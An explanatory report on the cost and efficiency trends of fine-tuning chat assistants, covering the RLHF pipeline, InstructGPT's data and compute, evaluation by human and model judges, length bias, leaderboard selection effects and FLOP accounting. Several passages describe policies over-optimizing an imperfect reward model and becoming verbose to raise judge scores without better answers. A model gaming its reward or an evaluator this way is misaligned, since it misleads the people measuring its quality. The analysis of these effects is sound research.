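# Is fine-tuning chat assistants getting cheaper and making better use of human feedback?

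## How a chat assistant is fine-tuned and what the trend question asks

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a language model, a neural network that developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). This first stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), Meta's base model Llama 3.1 405B receives the unfinished line "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It completes the line with the right name, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a version of Llama 3.1 that the Allen Institute for AI trained further, names George W. Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

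Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. Today that includes a fast-growing amount of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Assistant fine-tuning is the part of post-training that turns a base model into a helpful, well-behaved chat assistant. It requires computation and human work, as people write example answers and judge the model's answers. The trend question is whether fine-tuning needs less computation or human work than it used to, and whether it makes better use of those examples and judgments.

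The historical starting point is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from GPT-3, its 2020 base model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the process. OpenAI later said that it had trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from small differences in data collection. Most later recipes add steps to this one or shorten it.

### The pipeline

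The first stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training adjusts the base model's weights to make those answers more probable, token by token. The loss function is the same as in pretraining, except that developers usually exclude the prompt's tokens so that the model learns to produce only the answers.

An example answer shows the model one acceptable response, but not how much worse another response would be or which responses to avoid. Comparisons provide that information. The model produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person marks which one is better. This is also quicker than writing an answer.

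Training cannot stop to ask a person about every new answer, so developers fit a reward model: a language model with its output layer replaced by one that gives a single number, the score. To connect scores with human choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for the chance that a judge prefers one item to another:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

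Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged.

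Fitting the reward model means choosing its weights so that the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. For each pair, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected. The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the preferred answer one point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one point below.

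The last stage is reinforcement learning. The assistant in training, now called the policy, receives a prompt and produces an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an established algorithm of this kind. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

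The policy is $\pi$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it answers prompt $x$ with $y$. $D$ is the set of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over prompts from $D$ and answers from the policy. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, normally the SFT model. The logarithm measures how far the policy has moved from that copy. If the policy has become ten times as likely as the copy to give some answer, that answer's score drops by $\beta \times 2.3$. Averaged over the policy's answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The developer sets $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to the copy even when moving away would earn more reward.

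The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates human judgement. It was trained on a limited set of answers, and a policy that moves far enough from them will produce text that scores well but that people dislike. Lambert calls this over-optimization. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also rewarded the policy for continuing to predict pretraining text. They added this term because PPO on its own had lowered the model's scores on several public language tests.

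This sequence, from comparisons to reward model to policy, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can repeat it by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers. They can also shorten it with direct preference optimization, a 2023 method that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

### What InstructGPT took

Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and Scale AI. Some prompts came from these contractors and others from customers who had tried earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website.

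| Stage | Training prompts | From labellers | From customers | What people added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The figure of 12,725 SFT examples is higher than the number of separate pieces of writing, because the researchers built several examples from a single labeller's instruction by pairing it with different sampled sets of worked examples. The answers were also short, averaging 38 tokens on labellers' own prompts and 88 on customers' prompts. The human-written answers total roughly 620,000 tokens, including validation data.

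Each ranking produces many comparisons for training the reward model. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so 33,207 prompts became roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. But those pairs are not independent evidence, and when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Keeping every pair from a prompt together in one training step prevented this overfitting and reduced computation.

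The judgements were also noisy. Labellers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and the team collected only one judgement for most comparisons. Reward models trained on some labellers' judgements predicted those labellers' choices 72.4% of the time and other labellers' choices 69.6% of the time.

The SFT run for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of compute, and the reinforcement-learning run took 60. Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640. A petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion ($10^{15}$) arithmetic operations a second for a day, or $8.64 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, so the three figures come to about $4.2 \times 10^{20}$, $5.2 \times 10^{21}$ and $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. Together the two fine-tuning runs used less than 2% of the pretraining compute. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, points out that these figures leave out the cost of collecting human labels.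 Ouyang and colleagues wrote that data collection and all training runs, including experiments, had cost a fraction of what GPT-3 cost, but they did not say what fraction.

Labellers preferred the answers of the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a carefully chosen prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger. These results compare fine-tuned models with an untuned one. Measuring progress in fine-tuning requires comparing an older fine-tuning method with a newer one.

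Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, also care about this cost. Ouyang and colleagues argued that developers might not adopt an alignment technique with a high "alignment tax", meaning lost performance elsewhere, and they saw the modest cost of InstructGPT as good news for adoption. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, recalls in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023) that most researchers he spoke to before then thought training on expensive human evaluations was impractical. The same doubt applied to more ambitious proposals that also learn from expensive evaluations, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge. Christiano also addresses the worry that better RLHF makes AI products more profitable and so hastens dangerous capabilities, an effect he thinks is real but small.

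### From a single comparison to written criticism

InstructGPT's reward model learned only from how people ranked answers, but people can convey much more than a ranking. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) defines a feedback type as a kind of interaction in which a human conveys some information about their preferences. The types in use differ widely in how much information they convey.

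A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one answer, which many chat products collect from ordinary users, is among the least informative kinds of feedback. A single comparison between two answers is about as uninformative. It has two possible outcomes, so it carries at most one bit of information, and less when labellers disagree. A ranking of nine answers without ties has 362,880 possible outcomes, or about 18.5 bits, which is why the 36 pairs inside it provide less information than 36 separate comparisons.

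Labellers can also grade answers, either by scoring a single answer from 1 to 5 or by recording how strongly they prefer one answer to another. Early work at Anthropic used an eight-point preference scale with no option for a tie. Lambert notes that the developers there, as in other projects, reduced these ratings to which answer was better before training the reward model, which discarded the strength of the preference. Ratings can also cover separate attributes. In the InstructGPT evaluations, labellers gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether it had made up facts or ignored a constraint in the instruction.

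Rich feedback here means any feedback beyond a choice of the better answer, including ratings by attribute, marked passages, edits, written criticism and users' replies. Marking a wrong passage shows the training method where the error is, and an edit also supplies the correction. A written critique can give the reason, which might apply to many other answers. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that comparisons were not necessarily the most efficient signal, and that labellers could edit answers or criticise them in words. Four years later, Lambert still lists fine-grained and natural-language feedback among the alternatives that developers have pursued in less detail, and says they provide a richer signal but make data collection more complicated.

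A fifty-word critique contains far more bits than a comparison, but most of those bits are about English rather than the answer. How much a model learns from the critique depends on whether a training method can turn its advice into a useful change of weights, which has to be measured.

### Three claims to test

"Fine-tuning is getting more efficient" can mean any of these:

1. Reaching a given quality takes less compute than it used to.
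2. Reaching a given quality takes less human data: fewer example answers, fewer comparisons, fewer hours of labelling.
3. An hour of a person's time teaches the model more when the person gives rich feedback instead of comparisons.

For compute and for human data the natural measure is an efficiency gain,

$$G(q) = \frac{R_{\text{old}}(q)}{R_{\text{new}}(q)}$$

where $q$ is the quality to reach and $R$ the amount of the resource that each method needs to reach it. If an old recipe needed 30,000 ranked prompts and a new one got the same win rate from 10,000 (invented numbers), the gain in human data would be 3. The claim about rich feedback fits the same formula, with comparisons as the old method, rich feedback as the new one and labelling time as the resource.

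It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these for evidence for another, and use of one resource can fall while use of another rises. If a developer replaces its labellers with a language model that judges answers, it needs far less human data but more compute to run the judging model. Direct preference optimization removes the reinforcement-learning loop and its computation but still needs a preferred and a rejected answer for every prompt. With written criticism, a model might learn from a tenth as many labelled answers, but if each takes ten times as long to label, the total labelling time is the same. A better base model can also improve the finished assistant without any change to the fine-tuning recipe, and that improvement should be credited to pretraining.

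Lambert writes in his book that as training recipes age, making models with the same characteristics becomes easier and takes less data. His impression deserves some weight because he has trained many such models at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI. But he gives no measurement to support it, and in the next sentence he describes how post-training as a whole is growing to include more steps, algorithms and datasets.

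Both can be true, since one is about matching an old model and the other is about building the best new one. These goals can require very different amounts of data. The 2024 recipe for Tülu 3 used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, nearly 80 times InstructGPT's number, and about a million preference pairs. But most of those examples came from other language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, rather than from people. So fine-tuning could be using less human data even as the total amount of data grows.

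It is also unclear why the old results become easier to match. The cause could be better fine-tuning methods, stronger base models, or the supply of ready-made answers from assistants that someone else has already paid to train. Telling these apart would require running an old recipe and a new one on the same base model to the same quality.

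## Choosing the level of quality to hold fixed

Measuring an efficiency gain means comparing what two methods need to reach the same quality $q$, so the result depends on how $q$ is measured. Suppose a team fine-tunes a small open model in a day and reports that it matches ChatGPT. If that means people like its answers as much as ChatGPT's, the cost of reaching that level has fallen sharply. But if it means the answers are correct as often, the model may never have reached ChatGPT's level, and then the day of training is no evidence about the cost of doing so. Research groups published evidence for both readings in May 2023.

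Most requests to an assistant have no single right answer, so developers mainly measure quality by asking a judge to pick the better of two answers. The judge can be a paid rater, a visitor to a website or another language model.

### Win rates and ratings

The simplest measure of quality is a human win rate against a fixed baseline model. Both models answer the same prompts and people pick the better answer, as in the comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3. Because the baseline never changes, the win rates of a 2022 recipe and a 2026 recipe can be compared on the same scale.

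Small tests give very rough win rates. With $n$ independent votes, the 95% interval around a win rate $p$ is about $\pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. To get it down to plus or minus 2 points around 50%, a team needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}400 \text{ votes.}$$

With 255 prompts and one verdict on each, the interval is plus or minus 6 points. With 80 prompts it is 11.

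Public arenas avoid the cost of paid raters by letting anyone vote. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known one, Chatbot Arena, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two models and votes before seeing their names. The site collected about 30,000 votes in its first month. It took the name Arena in January 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *Arena (AI platform)*, and now claims more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes.

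The models on an arena do not all meet each other equally often, so the organisers fit the Bradley-Terry model to all the votes and turn each model's strength into a rating. The scale comes from Elo ratings in chess. A lead of $d$ points corresponds to a win rate of

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

so a 50-point lead gives $1/(1+10^{-0.125})$, or about 57%. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. This is the formula behind reward models in different units, with one point of reward equal to about 174 rating points. Near 50%, two points of win rate are worth about 14 rating points, so even after 2,400 votes between two models, a ten-point lead could easily be noise.

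### Automatic judges

Live voting is too slow for a developer who wants to check every training run, so Zheng and colleagues tried using a strong language model as the judge. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, such as writing, roleplay and maths. GPT-4's judgments matched people's more than 80% of the time, which is about how often people agreed with each other.

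AlpacaEval has 805 instructions. For each one, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with its own, and the score is the tested model's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) later added a correction for length. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) built Arena-Hard from 500 demanding prompts, selected from 200,000 that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. The judge compares each answer with one from a fixed model, such as the March 2023 version of GPT-4, and judges every pair in both orders.

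Li and colleagues compared these measures on 20 leading models from April 2024. They counted two models as separated if the 95% intervals of their scores did not overlap.

| Yardstick | Prompts per model | Judge | Pairs of models separated | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 160 | Language model | 22.6% | $10 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 800 | Language model | 83.2% | $10 |
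| Arena-Hard | 500 | Language model | 87.4% | $20 |
| Chatbot Arena | Over 10,000 | Visitors | 85.8% | Very high |

Each of the two newer tests does best in the paper by its own developers. Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. Li and colleagues report 0.92 for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 0.93 for Arena-Hard in their comparison, although they report a correlation of 98.6% for Arena-Hard in their abstract.

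Arena is still in use, and its *Leaderboard Changelog* lists models added in October 2026. *FairJudge* (2026), a paper on training better judge models, still cites MT-Bench beside Chatbot Arena as an established protocol. But in 2024 MT-Bench could already separate fewer than a quarter of pairs of leading models, so it is of little use for ranking today's models.

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have a related problem, because their usual opponents date from 2023. Every good model beats a weak enough opponent nearly every time. Win rates of 97% and 99% correspond to leads of about 604 and 798 rating points. With that 194-point difference, the stronger model would beat the other 75% of the time, yet on 500 prompts the confidence interval around 97% is plus or minus 1.5 percentage points. When a benchmark is saturated in this way, many models score near 100% with overlapping intervals.

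Saturation is much less of a problem for measuring the trend. If $q$ is the level of a good 2023 assistant, a recipe that just reaches it will score near the middle of the scale, where the test can still tell models apart. So AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are probably still useful for measuring what it costs today to match a 2023 model, but poor for comparing the best models of 2026.

An automatic judge must also be able to identify the correct answer. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing each pair in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 verdicts. With a reference solution in the prompt, it did so in 3 of 20. *JudgeBench* (2024), a test of automatic judges, ran GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's judging prompt and reported an overall score of 56.57%. Harder prompts separate strong models better, but they also make it more likely that the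 judge cannot identify the better answer.

### How a score can rise without better answers

Longer answers can raise a model's score from an automatic judge even when they are no better. Dubois and colleagues changed only one line of GPT-4 Turbo's prompt and measured its AlpacaEval win rate against its own ordinary answers. It won 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

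Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ the opponent, $L$ the length of an answer and $s$ the standard deviation of the length differences. The $\theta$ terms stand for the models' general strength, $\phi$ for the effect of length, and the last term for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The adjusted win rate is the fitted equation's average prediction over all instructions, with the length difference set to zero. This adjustment narrows GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%.

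The length correction reversed some results. A 7-billion-parameter fine-tune from the company Snorkel AI, which sampled 16 answers and kept the best, had scored 34.9% against GPT-4's 23.6%, with answers nearly twice as long. After the correction, it scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 38.1%. In the 2024 Interconnects newsletter post *How RLHF works, part 2*, Lambert argued that no RLHF could make a model of that size beat GPT-4, whatever papers claimed. Preference training often raised AlpacaEval scores without a matching rise on Chatbot Arena, which he called a "chattiness paradox". The length correction is also imperfect. In another Interconnects post that year, *RLHF roundup*, he described his own team's PPO models as "extremely yappy" despite their high length-controlled scores.

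Judges may also favour their own family of models. Compared with human raters, GPT-4 gave its own answers a 10% higher win rate in Zheng and colleagues' data, and Claude v1 gave its own a 25% higher one. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers thought their data too limited to settle the matter. When Dubois and colleagues had three different judges rank five models, the ranking stayed the same but the win rates changed. Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus as judge, 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo and 45.5% with Mistral Large itself. A stable ranking is enough for a leaderboard, but measuring an efficiency gain requires stable win rates, so a second judge from another developer is worth running. This is especially important when the training data came from the first judge's family, because GPT-4, for example, may favour a model that has learned to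 write like GPT-4.

Arena ratings have a different weakness when compared over time, because the gaps between them depend on which models are competing and what visitors ask. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about 2 million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models and found that the organisers had retired 205 of them, mostly without notice, by cutting how often visitors saw them to almost zero. The prompts also changed, with the share in Russian rising from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

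Singh and colleagues simulated four models with different strengths on two kinds of task, and shifted the mix of tasks halfway through. Removing one model at that point changed the final order of the remaining models. Arena has also changed its scoring rules. In 2026 it introduced a factuality adjustment for text scores and began using automatic scores until enough people have voted. The difference between a 2024 rating and a 2026 rating may therefore reflect these changes as well as differences between the models.

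Developers can also choose which results the public sees. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested on the arena shortly before it released Llama 4. If a developer tests many variants and publishes only the best score, that score will, on average, be inflated by luck. As a check, the researchers entered the same small model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them.

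The intervals around those two scores were about plus or minus 21 points, which implies a standard error of nearly 11. With that much noise, the best of ten identical copies would score about 16 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 21. Real differences between variants add to this. Singh and colleagues' simulations show larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 from twenty in another. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the arena, but the duplicate experiment does not depend on their motives.

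In their last experiment, they fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model three times with the same number of steps and batch size, changing only the share of training data that came from the arena. With no arena data, the model won 23.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. With 30% it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, the three models scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Anyone who measured quality by Arena-Hard alone would record a large efficiency gain at constant compute, but much of it would come from training on prompts like those in the test.

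### Guanaco and the imitation models of 2023

*QLoRA* (2023), a paper on a memory-saving way to fine-tune, introduced Guanaco, a family of assistants built on Meta's LLaMA base models. The researchers used only supervised fine-tuning, on conversations from OASST1, a crowd-sourced collection. They then gave 80 prompts to Guanaco and ChatGPT and had GPT-4 mark each answer out of ten. The 65-billion-parameter Guanaco got 99.3% of ChatGPT's total, plus or minus 4.4 points. Its score was higher when GPT-4 saw its answer first (101.9%) than when GPT-4 saw ChatGPT's first (96.7%).

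Human raters favored Guanaco even more. On the same 80 prompts, their choices gave Guanaco a rating of 1,023 and ChatGPT 916, which corresponds to a win rate of about 65% for Guanaco. But on a larger set of 953 prompts, with GPT-4 judging, ChatGPT was slightly ahead, by 1,015 to 1,008. Agreement was modest both among the human raters (0.42) and between GPT-4 and the human majority (0.25), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also disagreed with each other about many of the pairs.

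Fine-tuning had not improved the model's knowledge. Guanaco 65B scored 62.2% on MMLU, while its base model scored 63.4%. When the researchers fine-tuned the same base model on FLAN v2, a collection of academic language tasks, it got the best MMLU score, 63.9%, but only 48.4% of ChatGPT's total on the chat prompts.

The 13-billion-parameter Guanaco, one of the smaller versions, had earned 90.4% of ChatGPT's marks but did much worse on a later test. On length-controlled AlpacaEval, its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 3.0%, compared with 19.3% for a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, Guanaco 13B would then beat GPT-3.5 Turbo only about 11% of the time. This conversion is rough because the prompts and the GPT-3.5 version differ between the two tests. But it does show that earning 90% of ChatGPT's score is a poor guide to how often a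 model would beat it. An assistant that gets 7 out of 10 for every answer has 88% of the marks of one that always gets 8, and could lose every comparison.

OASST1's rules barred contributors from using GPT models, so Guanaco did not copy ChatGPT, but several other assistants that spring did. Vicuna's developers trained it on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online, and claimed it reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned base models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, most of it from shared conversations.

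For the human evaluation, 71 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. The researchers left out coding prompts because crowd workers could not judge them reliably. Each pair got three votes, and the majority decided. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

They then checked facts with Natural Questions, a set of questions that people can answer from Wikipedia.

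| Model | Fine-tuning data | Natural Questions accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | None | 20 |
| LLaMA 13B | Broad ChatGPT conversations | 15 |
| LLaMA 13B | 6,000 ChatGPT examples of this kind of question | 27 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 |

The model that had impressed the raters scored lower on this test of knowledge than its base model. More imitation data did not improve knowledge, coding or problem-solving, and the human ratings soon stopped rising too. A larger base model improved both these abilities and the ratings. Narrow imitation worked better, with 6,000 targeted examples closing most of the gap on the one task they covered.

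The models had learned the style of ChatGPT's answers. When ChatGPT wrote a list, the base model also wrote one 13% of the time and the imitation model 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. In GPT-4's ratings, the share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without expert knowledge or much time saw a confident, well-organised answer and missed its errors. GPT-4's judgments showed the same trends as the crowd workers', so replacing the workers with GPT-4 would not have exposed the problem.

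The efficiency formula gives very different results depending on how $q$ is set. With $q$ set at the crowd workers' approval, a modest run on free data came close to ChatGPT, so the apparent gain was very large. But broad imitation did not reach ChatGPT's factual accuracy with any amount of data tested, so no gain can be calculated with $q$ set at that level.

The first measurement did reflect real gains, though. The imitation models got better at following instructions and answering in a clear form, which is a large part of what assistant fine-tuning is for. They also picked up ChatGPT's habit of avoiding toxic replies. The mistake in 2023 was to assume that because imitation could match ChatGPT's style cheaply, it could match everything else cheaply too. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly draws out what a base model already knows, and that imitation can replace expensive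 human data if the base model is strong enough. They tested only supervised fine-tuning, and noted that reinforcement learning with the stronger model's feedback might do better.

### A rule for trends over several years

An estimate of the trend over several years should hold everything fixed except the fine-tuning recipe, and should require the new recipe to match the old one on both preference and accuracy. The old recipe's result is a sensible target because a new recipe that just matches it will win about 50% of direct comparisons, far from any ceiling.

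In practice that means keeping a fixed set of prompts out of all training data and saving the old model's answers to them, since a company can withdraw a model at any time. The same judge model should compare old and new answers in both orders, with a correction for length. A judge from another developer should repeat the comparison, and people should check a sample. If the original judge becomes unavailable, its replacement should score the saved answers again, so that no series mixes scores from different judges. Arena ratings are best used as a rough check, and only between models that visitors were comparing in the same period.

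The accuracy test should use questions with known answers, and the new model's score should not fall below the old model's by more than the margin of error. If a recipe passes the preference test but fails the accuracy test, a forecaster should count it as a cheaper way to reach a style of answering, not as a cheaper way to reach the old model's quality.

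## Counting the compute

Once the quality level is fixed, we can measure $R$, the resources each method needs to reach it. Compute can mostly be calculated by multiplying the arithmetic per token by the number of tokens, because a language model does nearly the same arithmetic for each one. But papers differ in which parts of the work they include and which units they use, so two figures for the same training run can differ severalfold.

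### From tokens to FLOP

A model with $N$ parameters does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter when it processes a token, or about $2N$ FLOP. Generating or scoring a token takes only this forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which computes how the loss depends on every weight and on every intermediate result. Each of these two computations takes about $2N$ FLOP, so training takes about $6N$ FLOP per token. The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), uses it to compare the training compute of different models.

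Here $N$ is the number of parameters active for a given token, since a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its weights. *EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) describes an Italian model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. Training it therefore takes 18 billion FLOP per token, rather than the 96 billion it would take if all the parameters were active.

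The rule also ignores some of the compute used in attention, the step in which a token draws on earlier ones. This part grows with the length of the text. By the formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a model 4,096 units wide (a common width at 8 billion parameters) needs about 2% more compute than the rule gives with 1,000 tokens of text, and about 65% more with 32,000. The rule is therefore accurate enough for ordinary chat answers but gives much too low a figure for very long reasoning.

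The compute count has to include every token the model processes. InstructGPT's supervised run took $4.2 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP. At $6 \times 175$ billion FLOP per token, that is about 400 million tokens, or 650 times the 620,000 tokens of human-written answers. The gap probably comes from prompts, padding and repeated passes over the data.

### The cost of each method

Supervised fine-tuning takes $6N$ FLOPs per token. Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes $8N$, because a frozen reference copy of the model also scores each answer, which adds $2N$. DPO trains the policy on two answers per prompt, so each prompt takes about 2.7 times as much compute as in supervised fine-tuning with answers of the same length.

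For PPO, the count has to include generating each answer and scoring it with the reward model and the reference copy. PPO also trains a value model, which predicts from a partial answer how much reward the finished answer will earn. PPO uses these predictions to identify which tokens helped. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value model. Instead, it samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

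| Method | Generation | Reward model | Reference copy | Policy training | Value model | Total per answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | – | – | $6N$ | – | $6N$ |
| DPO | – | – | $2N$ | $6N$ | – | $8N$ |
| GRPO | $2N$ | $2N$ | $2N$ | $6N$ | – | $12N$ |
| PPO | $2N$ | $2N$ | $2N$ | $6N$ | $6N$ | $18N$ |

Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) list the same components in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*. Their PPO total is $20N$ because they have the value model score each answer once before training on it.

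These totals depend on several assumptions:

- **All the models are the same size.** In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the value model starts as a copy of the reward model, so those two match, but neither has to match the policy. Interconnects describes an experiment that paired a 13-billion-parameter policy with a 70-billion-parameter reward model. Scoring a token then costs 140 billion FLOP, more than the 130 billion for generation, the reference copy and policy training together.
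- **Each sampled answer gets one training pass.** With $k$ passes, PPO costs $(6 + 12k)N$. Four passes bring it to $54N$, three times the figure in the table.
- **Prompts are short.** Ordinary DPO processes the prompt once with each answer, as *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (2024) points out. With a 1,000-token prompt and two 200-token answers, it processes 2,400 tokens, six times the number of answer tokens.
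- **The answers for SFT and DPO already exist.** If a model has to write them first, that adds at least $2N$ per token, with $N$ the size of the model that writes them.

Papers count the compute for GRPO differently. *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts $8N$, which includes a reference model but no separate generation step. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also counts $8N$ for reinforcement learning, but includes generation and no reference model. *sGPO* (2026) counts $10N$ for a task where a program checks the answers, then uses $12N$ to allow for overheads. If someone took $12N$ for an old method from one paper and $8N$ for a new method from another, they would find a 1.5-fold efficiency gain that came entirely from the difference in counting.

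### A worked budget

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 1 billion tokens of example answers. Supervised fine-tuning costs

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 10^9 = 4.8 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP.}$$

A GPU working at $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second would finish in 120,000 seconds, or about 33 hours. That speed is about 40% of the peak of an Nvidia H100, a common training chip. Engineers call this percentage model FLOP utilisation.

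Many runs fall well short of 40% utilisation. Llama 3.1's developers reported 38–43%, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026), but *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady pretraining and 18% including restarts. *BYOD* (2026) checked its 40% assumption against a language model whose developers had published their GPU-hours. The estimate was 77,519 GPU-hours, but the developers had reported 130,000, which implies 23.9% utilisation. At 20%, the run in this example would take about 67 hours.

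Now suppose the same model goes through PPO with 100,000 prompts and four 500-token answers to each, or 200 million answer tokens:

$$18 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (2 \times 10^8) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{19} \text{ FLOP.}$$

GRPO on the same answers would take $1.9 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, and DPO on two existing answers per prompt would take $6.4 \times 10^{18}$. By this count, PPO takes 60% as much compute as the supervised run and would finish in 20 hours at $4 \times 10^{14}$ FLOP per second. In practice it takes longer, because generation uses the chip inefficiently.

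A model generates tokens one at a time, because each depends on the one before it, and at each step the GPU has to read all the model's weights from memory. At two bytes each, 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it needs almost 5 milliseconds to read them, while the arithmetic for one token would take less than 0.02 milliseconds. In training, the model processes all the tokens of a finished answer together, so the GPU can read the weights once for thousands of tokens.

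Developers get around this by generating many answers at once. On these figures, a GPU would need about 300 answers in progress before arithmetic became the limit. That number is hard to sustain because each answer takes up memory and answers finish at different times. *EfficientRollout* (2026) describes how a few long answers can keep a batch running after the others have finished, leaving much of the hardware underused.

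*RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that generation takes up more than 68.4% of RLHF's running time. If generation takes 70% of the time in this example and the other steps run at full speed, the PPO run needs about 59 GPU-hours instead of 20. The PPO run would then use 40% fewer FLOP than the supervised run but nearly 80% more GPU-hours. Lambert writes that RLHF takes more compute, data and time than instruction tuning, but in this example the comparison of compute depends on whether it is measured in FLOP or GPU-hours.

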